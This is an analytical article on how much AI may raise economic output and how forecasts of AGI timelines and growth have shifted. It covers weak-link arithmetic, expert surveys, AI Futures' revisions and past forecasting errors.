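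Labour's share of US output fell to 53 percent in the third quarter, the lowest since records began in 1947. The fall is consistent with machines replacing workers, but the share had been declining since long before ChatGPT.

### Weak links

AI could do a great deal of work very well and still raise total output only moderately if other tasks hold production back. Economists call those tasks *weak links*. In the strictest case, the economy needs tasks in fixed proportions, so more of one is useless without more of the others.

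Suppose that AI makes tasks accounting for 30 percent of all costs completely free, and that all the labour this frees moves to the other 70 percent. Each remaining task then gets 1/0.7 times as much labour as before, and output rises to

1 / (1 − 0.3) ≈ 1.43 times its original level

That is a 43 percent increase, or 3.6 percent a year if spread over ten years. In practice the gain would be smaller, because AI costs money to run and a programmer who loses their job needs time to retrain as a nurse.

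Once those automated tasks are free, improving them further would add nothing, and all spending would go to the tasks that still need people. This is the extreme case of Baumol's cost disease. Dourado put the world's media at 2 percent of output, so making it all free would raise total output by only about 2 percent.

The limit is less strict if people can replace some tasks with others, for example by using plentiful AI advice to avoid some doctor visits. The last column of the table assumes moderate substitution and an unlimited supply of the automated tasks.

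| Share of costs that becomes free | Output with fixed proportions | Growth per year over ten years | Output with some substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 1.05 times | 0.5 percent | 1.1 times |
| 30 percent | 1.43 times | 3.6 percent | 2 times |
| 50 percent | 2 times | 7.2 percent | 4 times |
| 90 percent | 10 times | 26 percent | 100 times |
| 99 percent | 100 times | 58 percent | 10,000 times |

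The table helps explain why economists and AI researchers make such different forecasts. Cowen's extra half a percentage point of growth a year, kept up for a decade, corresponds to AI making about 5 percent of costs free. Growth of 20 percent a year for a decade would require AI to make about 84 percent of costs free in the strict case. Someone who expects AI to take over most office work but little physical or personal work could reasonably expect a boom that falls well short of explosive growth.

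Automating the last tasks raises output far more than automating the first. Increasing the share of tasks AI can do from 30 to 40 percent raises output by about 17 percent, while going from 90 to 99 percent raises it tenfold. If AI could do everything, the formula would no longer give a finite answer, because human labour would not limit output. Growth would then depend on how fast the economy could build chips, robots and power stations, as in the models of explosive growth. So small gains today are not good evidence against large gains later, but they do mean AI is still far from being able to do almost all tasks.

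### Comparison with earlier technologies

The dates in the table are approximate and mostly for the United States. They also mark different kinds of adoption, since buying a computer was a bigger commitment than opening a chatbot.

| Technology | Introduction | Wide use | First clear gains in productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | First central power station, 1882 | Half of US homes by about 1925 | 1920s |
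| Computers | First commercial machines, early 1950s | Half of US homes by 2000 | Late 1990s |
| The internet | World Wide Web opened to the public, 1991 | Half of US homes by about 2001 | Late 1990s, though economists still debate how much it contributed |
| AI chatbots | ChatGPT, 2022 | About 1.2 billion weekly users by 2026 | None clearly visible yet |

The internet took until about 2005 to reach its first billion users. ChatGPT reached a billion in under four years, but only because billions of people already had phones, computers and internet connections. A popular website may be the fairest comparison, although few websites have led companies to raise their spending ninefold in a year.

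Computers and the internet helped raise US productivity growth from about 1.5 percent a year to nearly 3 percent for roughly a decade, and then the gain faded. AI could follow the same course faster. A few years of 3 percent growth would be a large benefit, but it would not be evidence of a take-off, because it would look just like the last computer boom.

### Signs of self-sustaining adoption

AI adoption would reach exit velocity if using AI produced enough profit and output to pay for more and better AI, which then attracted still more use. To show that this was happening, several measures would have to rise together, including AI use, profit, output and spending on AI. We can't tell from the share of firms using AI, because that share has to level off before 100 percent.

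| Measure | Latest figure | What would suggest self-sustaining adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue of the leading AI companies | Growth slowed at Anthropic and stalled at OpenAI in late 2026 | Growth that speeds up across the industry for a year or more |
| Operating results, third quarter of 2026 | Loss of $567 million at Anthropic and $10.9 billion at OpenAI | Profits that cover most of the cost of new computing power |
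| Respondents reporting an effect on earnings | 37 percent, no higher than in 2025 | A share that rises as firms use more agents |
| Software output | Much more code, somewhat more releases | Sales and use that grow as fast as the code |
| US productivity growth over a year | 2.1 percent | More than 4 percent for several years, and rising |

The revenue and productivity thresholds are judgements, but weaker ones would be easy to meet by accident. For example, productivity often jumps for a year after a recession. Profit figures also need careful interpretation. Anthropic made a loss in the third quarter, but would have made a profit without stock-based pay and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations. It blames the loss mainly on expensive short-term computing power.

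Even if AI revenue grew very fast, it would take some time to matter for the whole economy. If the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic doubled every year, it would reach 1 percent of today's world output in about three years and 10 percent in a little over six. At 1 percent, economists should be able to find AI's effect in national statistics without much dispute.

*The Jagged Boom* offers a simpler test, a bet that US economic growth will not average more than 5 percent a year from 2027 to 2029. Growth last averaged more than that over three years in the mid-1980s, when the economy was recovering from a recession. Growth above 5 percent without such a recovery would be strong evidence that AI had begun to speed up economic growth, though it would still be only about a quarter of the rate economists call explosive.

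## Forecasts for the next decade and how earlier ones fared

Forecasters disagree by decades about when AI will surpass people at most work, and by a factor of more than 400 about how much it will add to economic growth. Some of them are forecasting different events, but large disagreements remain even when the definitions nearly match. Past forecasters tended to underestimate how well AI would do on tests and overestimate how quickly it would change the world outside the laboratory.

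### Dates for advanced AI

In late 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for AI Impacts, a research project, and published the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a non-profit, regularly questions a panel of AI experts and a group of *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. FRI published their latest forecasts in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). The website Metaculus combines forecasts from anyone who wants to take part. The dates in the table are medians.

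| Who | When | Event | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | Late 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 | Science continues without major disruption |
| AI Impacts survey | Late 2023 | Machines can take over every occupation | 2116 | Same |
| FRI's experts | Spring 2026 | Most of the panel agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists | 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 |
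| FRI's superforecasters | Spring 2026 | Same | 2047 | Same |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 | None |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 | None |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | May to November 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028 | 35 to 65 percent | Same |
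| Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence within a year | About a third | Developers do not slow down |
| Erdil | Late November 2026 | Intelligence explosion before 2029 | About 20 percent | None |

In the AI Impacts survey, the median date for machines taking over every occupation is 69 years later than the median date for machines being able to do every task. Yet machines that can do every task can presumably take over every occupation. People seem to answer differently when the question is worded in terms of jobs instead of tasks, which makes both dates hard to trust.

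Metaculus has two questions, each defined by a list of tests. The "weakly general" question requires one system to hold a convincing conversation, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn an old Atari game, among other things. The 2032 question also requires a robot that can assemble a complicated model car from instructions. A company could automate its research without passing either set of tests, or pass the first set without being close to automating its research.

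Different definitions don't explain the gap between FRI's panel and AI Futures, though. FRI counts an AI as AGI if it outperforms 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. AI Futures' TED-AI has to match the best experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is at least as demanding for nearly every occupation. Yet AI Futures gives TED-AI roughly even odds of arriving before 2028, about two decades before FRI's median. That median assumes AGI arrives before 2100, which FRI's experts gave only an 80 percent chance. This implies a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050, so the real gap is slightly larger than the table suggests.

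Timing may explain some of the gap. The surveys and Metaculus figures all predate METR's November assessment of Anthropic, which Rodriguez says changed the minds of experts who had expected such an acceleration later. But AI Futures' forecasts were already far ahead of the panels' in August.

### Forecasts of economic growth

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), by the economist Tom Cunningham, collects published estimates of AI's effect on growth over roughly the next decade. They range from those in a paper by Daron Acemoglu of MIT to those from Epoch AI's GATE model. The last column of the table shows how large an economy that would otherwise grow at 2 percent a year would be after ten years under each estimate.

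| Estimate | Extra growth per year | Economy after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| No effect from AI | 0 | 1.22 times |
| Acemoglu (2024) | 0.07 points | 1.23 times |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model (2025) | 0.15 points | 1.24 times |
| OECD (2025), for the most exposed countries | 0.4 to 1.3 points | 1.27 to 1.38 times |
| Goldman Sachs (2023) | 1.5 points | 1.41 times |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek (2023) | 2.8 points | 1.60 times |
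| Korinek and Suh (2024) | 18 percent in total | 5.2 times |
| GATE (2025) | 30 percent in total | 13.8 times |

Not all of these are predictions. Korinek and Suh calculate what happens if AI can do all work within 20 years, and Erdil, the lead author of GATE, said he did not personally expect 30 percent growth over the next ten years. The estimates also measure different things. Acemoglu's is for total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra labour and capital don't explain, while others are for output per worker or the whole economy.

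Acemoglu's calculation is short enough to repeat. He assumes that AI can affect 20 percent of tasks, that companies will find it profitable to automate 23 percent of those within ten years, and that this saves 27 percent of the labour cost. If labour makes up about 57 percent of the total cost, productivity rises by

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.007

or 0.7 percent over the decade. The Penn Wharton estimate and one by the International Monetary Fund use the same 23 percent, so the low forecasts are not independent of one another. If that one figure is badly wrong, all three are too low.

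Insiders at AI companies are far more optimistic. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* mentions Amodei's suggestion of 10 to 15 percent growth a year, and points to an article that calls double-digit growth in rich countries extremely unlikely over the next 10 to 15 years. It also quotes Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas advising people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which it converts to growth of 100 percent a year. Douglas may have meant something less extreme, since an economy that doubles twice in a decade grows at only 15 percent a year.

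Even 10 percent annual growth would be hard to average over the next decade, because each year of ordinary growth raises the rate needed in later years. If growth is 3 percent for the first three years, it has to average 13 percent for the other seven. Some economists quoted in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, since none has done so. This lack of precedent is a strong reason for caution, unless AI can replace labour in general.

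Some people with short timelines for AI expect modest growth at first. In *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Matthew Barnett, on the optimistic side, expects growth to pass 5 percent only around 2035 to 2040.

Most economists polled expect some benefit from AI or are unsure. When the Kent Clark Center asked its American panel whether AI would substantially raise the growth of income per person over ten years, 46 percent agreed, 47 percent were uncertain and 8 percent disagreed, with answers weighted by confidence. European economists gave almost the same answers. The question did not define "substantially". Olivier Blanchard, who agreed, had in mind an increase in productivity growth of at least half a percentage point.

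### Whether people disagree about AI or about economics

Cunningham thinks these forecasts differ mainly because the forecasters expect different levels of AI progress: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) tested this claim by asking people what would happen to the American economy under a given level of AI progress. In its "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do. Economists gave this scenario a 14 percent chance on average.

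| Group | Growth in 2045–2049, all things considered | Growth in the rapid scenario | Typical 80 percent range in the rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 percent | 3.5 percent | 1.0 to 7.0 percent |
| AI experts | 3.0 percent | 5.3 percent | 2.3 to 9.3 percent |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 percent | 4.0 percent | 1.0 to 7.0 percent |
| General public | 2.8 percent | 4.5 percent | 2.5 to 7.1 percent |

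When economists assumed rapid progress, their median growth forecast rose by one percentage point and their uncertainty grew. If Cunningham were right, they should have predicted enormous growth and largely agreed with one another. Karger and colleagues also calculated that most of the spread in long-run forecasts came from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy.

Only 147 of the 4,866 experts invited finished the survey. Depending on the question, 11 to 21 percent of the economists gave mutually inconsistent probabilities. The scenario also leaves room for disagreement about AI, because "most" tasks might mean 70 percent or 99 percent. If the remaining tasks limit total output, that difference alone could multiply it many times over.

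Acemoglu's formula provides another test of the claim. If AI can affect half of all tasks, and companies automate all of them and save 80 percent of the labour cost, productivity rises by about 23 percent in ten years, or 2.1 percent a year. That is 30 times his own estimate. So assumptions about what AI can do, and how cheaply, are enough to explain the gap between the lowest forecasts and Goldman Sachs's. But they leave the formula's result far below growth of 20 or 30 percent a year, which requires a different economic mechanism, such as GATE's loop between output and investment. Cunningham's claim therefore works well for the forecasts below about 3 percent, but not for the gap between those and explosive growth.

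AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) takes a position between the two. It traces the range of forecasts to three assumptions, which it argues people can already start testing.

### How *AI 2027* has fared

AI Futures has checked its 2025 scenario by comparing how fast various quantities moved in reality and in the scenario. Its first assessment, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that events were moving about 65 percent as fast as predicted. An early outside check, *Checking in on AI-2027*, was more favorable and judged that reality was only about a month behind the predictions for mid-2025.

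Second Thoughts objected that this figure mainly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction. By the group's own estimates, AI's uplift to research was only 17 percent of what the scenario predicted, and AI company revenue was 80 percent. The group replied that revenue had since passed the prediction. Both sides have a point, because the overall grade depends on how much weight each quantity gets. Uplift matters far more to a take-off than the number of data centres does.

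In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues raised the grade to between 70 and 90 percent. They had removed some older predictions, so the two grades aren't fully comparable. Their biggest numerical error was in predicting public attention to AI, although they suspected they had chosen a poor survey to measure it. The scenario also had China's government merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026, and the leading American company protecting itself against the best criminal hackers, but neither seemed to have happened. The prediction that Chinese models would be about six months behind looked roughly right.

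AI's effect on the pace of research had been furthest behind the scenario, but METR's assessment then put it five months ahead, at least at Anthropic. The reversal is so large partly because this effect, known as uplift, is hard to measure. AI Futures had already lowered its estimate of what the uplift was when the scenario began. Naam finds that AI is still far behind the scenario in the length of real research tasks it can complete reliably.

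### How AI Futures changed its dates

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while the group was writing the scenario. The table shows later medians, mostly for the automated coder.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo), superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
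| About January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 |

The dates moved later around the start of 2026, largely because in a new model AI sped up research less before it could do all the coding. In November, the dates moved earlier because METR's evidence suggested a larger speedup. The November change is larger than it looks, since an SAR has to do everything an automated coder does and also choose good experiments.

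New data was not the only reason for the changes. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, cited faster growth in METR's time horizons, but Kokotajlo also changed his mind about how long a horizon an automated coder would need. He lowered it from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his estimated doubling time of four months, that judgement alone brings the date forward by about six months:

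4 months × log₂(3) ≈ 6.3 months

This may have been a reasonable judgement, but it shows how much a forecaster's impression of one model can matter in a quantitative forecast.

Lifland's revisions are even more striking. In 2025 the group's model gave a median of December 2028 for the superhuman coder, but he chose 2030 because the model might have flaws he hadn't noticed. In August 2026 he still thought 2030 looked more accurate. In ranges he and his colleagues published that month, he gave a 10 percent chance that an automated coder would arrive by June 2027. Three months later, he expected the harder milestone that same year.

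Good forecasters change their forecasts when the evidence changes, but a median that moves by two or three years within a few months is imprecise, and the ranges deserve more attention than the dates. In August, Kokotajlo's 80 percent range for the automated coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's was decades longer. The three forecasters' agreement in November is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they all relied heavily on the same report about one company.

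### Mistakes on both sides

Expert panels have repeatedly been surprised by AI's test results. In 2022, FRI asked superforecasters and experts how AI would perform by mid-2025 on three benchmarks, and when it would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes a 9.7 percent probability, and experts gave them 24.6 percent. For the Olympiad result, which came in July 2025, the figures were 2.3 and 8.6 percent. FRI said in 2026 that its current panel also seemed to be substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks. This is a reason to expect advanced AI earlier than the panel's median of 2050, though how much earlier is unclear.

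Specialists made similar mistakes. A comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes the blogger Scott Alexander's review of older forecasts by Cotra and Davidson. The review found that the forecasts were close on spending and chip prices but expected algorithms to improve by 30 percent a year, when the actual figure was about 200 percent. Compounded over five years, those rates would make algorithms 3.7 and 243 times as efficient, respectively. Cotra's estimate relied mainly on one paper about image recognition.

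In a more recent forecast noted by thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, well below METR's estimate for Anthropic.

Optimists' mistakes have mostly been about practical use. Before METR's trial with experienced programmers in early 2025, machine-learning experts predicted that AI would cut the programmers' time on tasks by 38 percent, and economists predicted 39 percent. Instead, AI slowed them down. In January 2025, Altman wrote that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produced. Yet the share of McKinsey's respondents who reported any effect on earnings was no higher in 2026 than in 2025. In March 2025, Amodei expected AI to be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. Even at Anthropic, Claude seems to have reached that share only in mid-2026, about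 a year later than he expected.

Being a year off is a small error when predicting such a large change, and anyone who dismissed Amodei's forecast made a bigger one. A year's error matters more if the forecast is that AI will automate research next year.

### What a good record can show

Nobody has a track record of forecasting take-offs, because none has happened. The best available evidence is how well people forecast benchmarks, revenue and adoption, but it can't distinguish a take-off from fast progress without one. Suppose someone gives equal odds to a take-off, fast progress without one, and slow progress, and recent test results are five times as likely under either of the first two as under the third. The chance of a take-off then rises from 33 to 45 percent, but so does the chance of fast progress without one. Good benchmark forecasts helped to rule out slow progress in AI's abilities,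 but they gave no reason to think a take-off more likely than fast progress without one.

Many readers came to admire Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, for its accuracy. He considered *AI 2027* more speculative because the earlier scenario mostly extended existing trends, whereas *AI 2027* extends them for about two years and then describes an intelligence explosion. The success of *AI 2027* so far has come almost entirely from the part that extends trends.

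People can soon check AI Futures' November forecast. If its medians are right, an SAR will probably exist by the end of 2027. But the forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, and companies have already begun to pause training. If there is no SAR by the start of 2028, the group could reasonably blame the pauses, but critics would also have reason to doubt that explanation. AI Futures could make the test fairer by publishing in advance how many months it expects each kind of pause to add to its dates.
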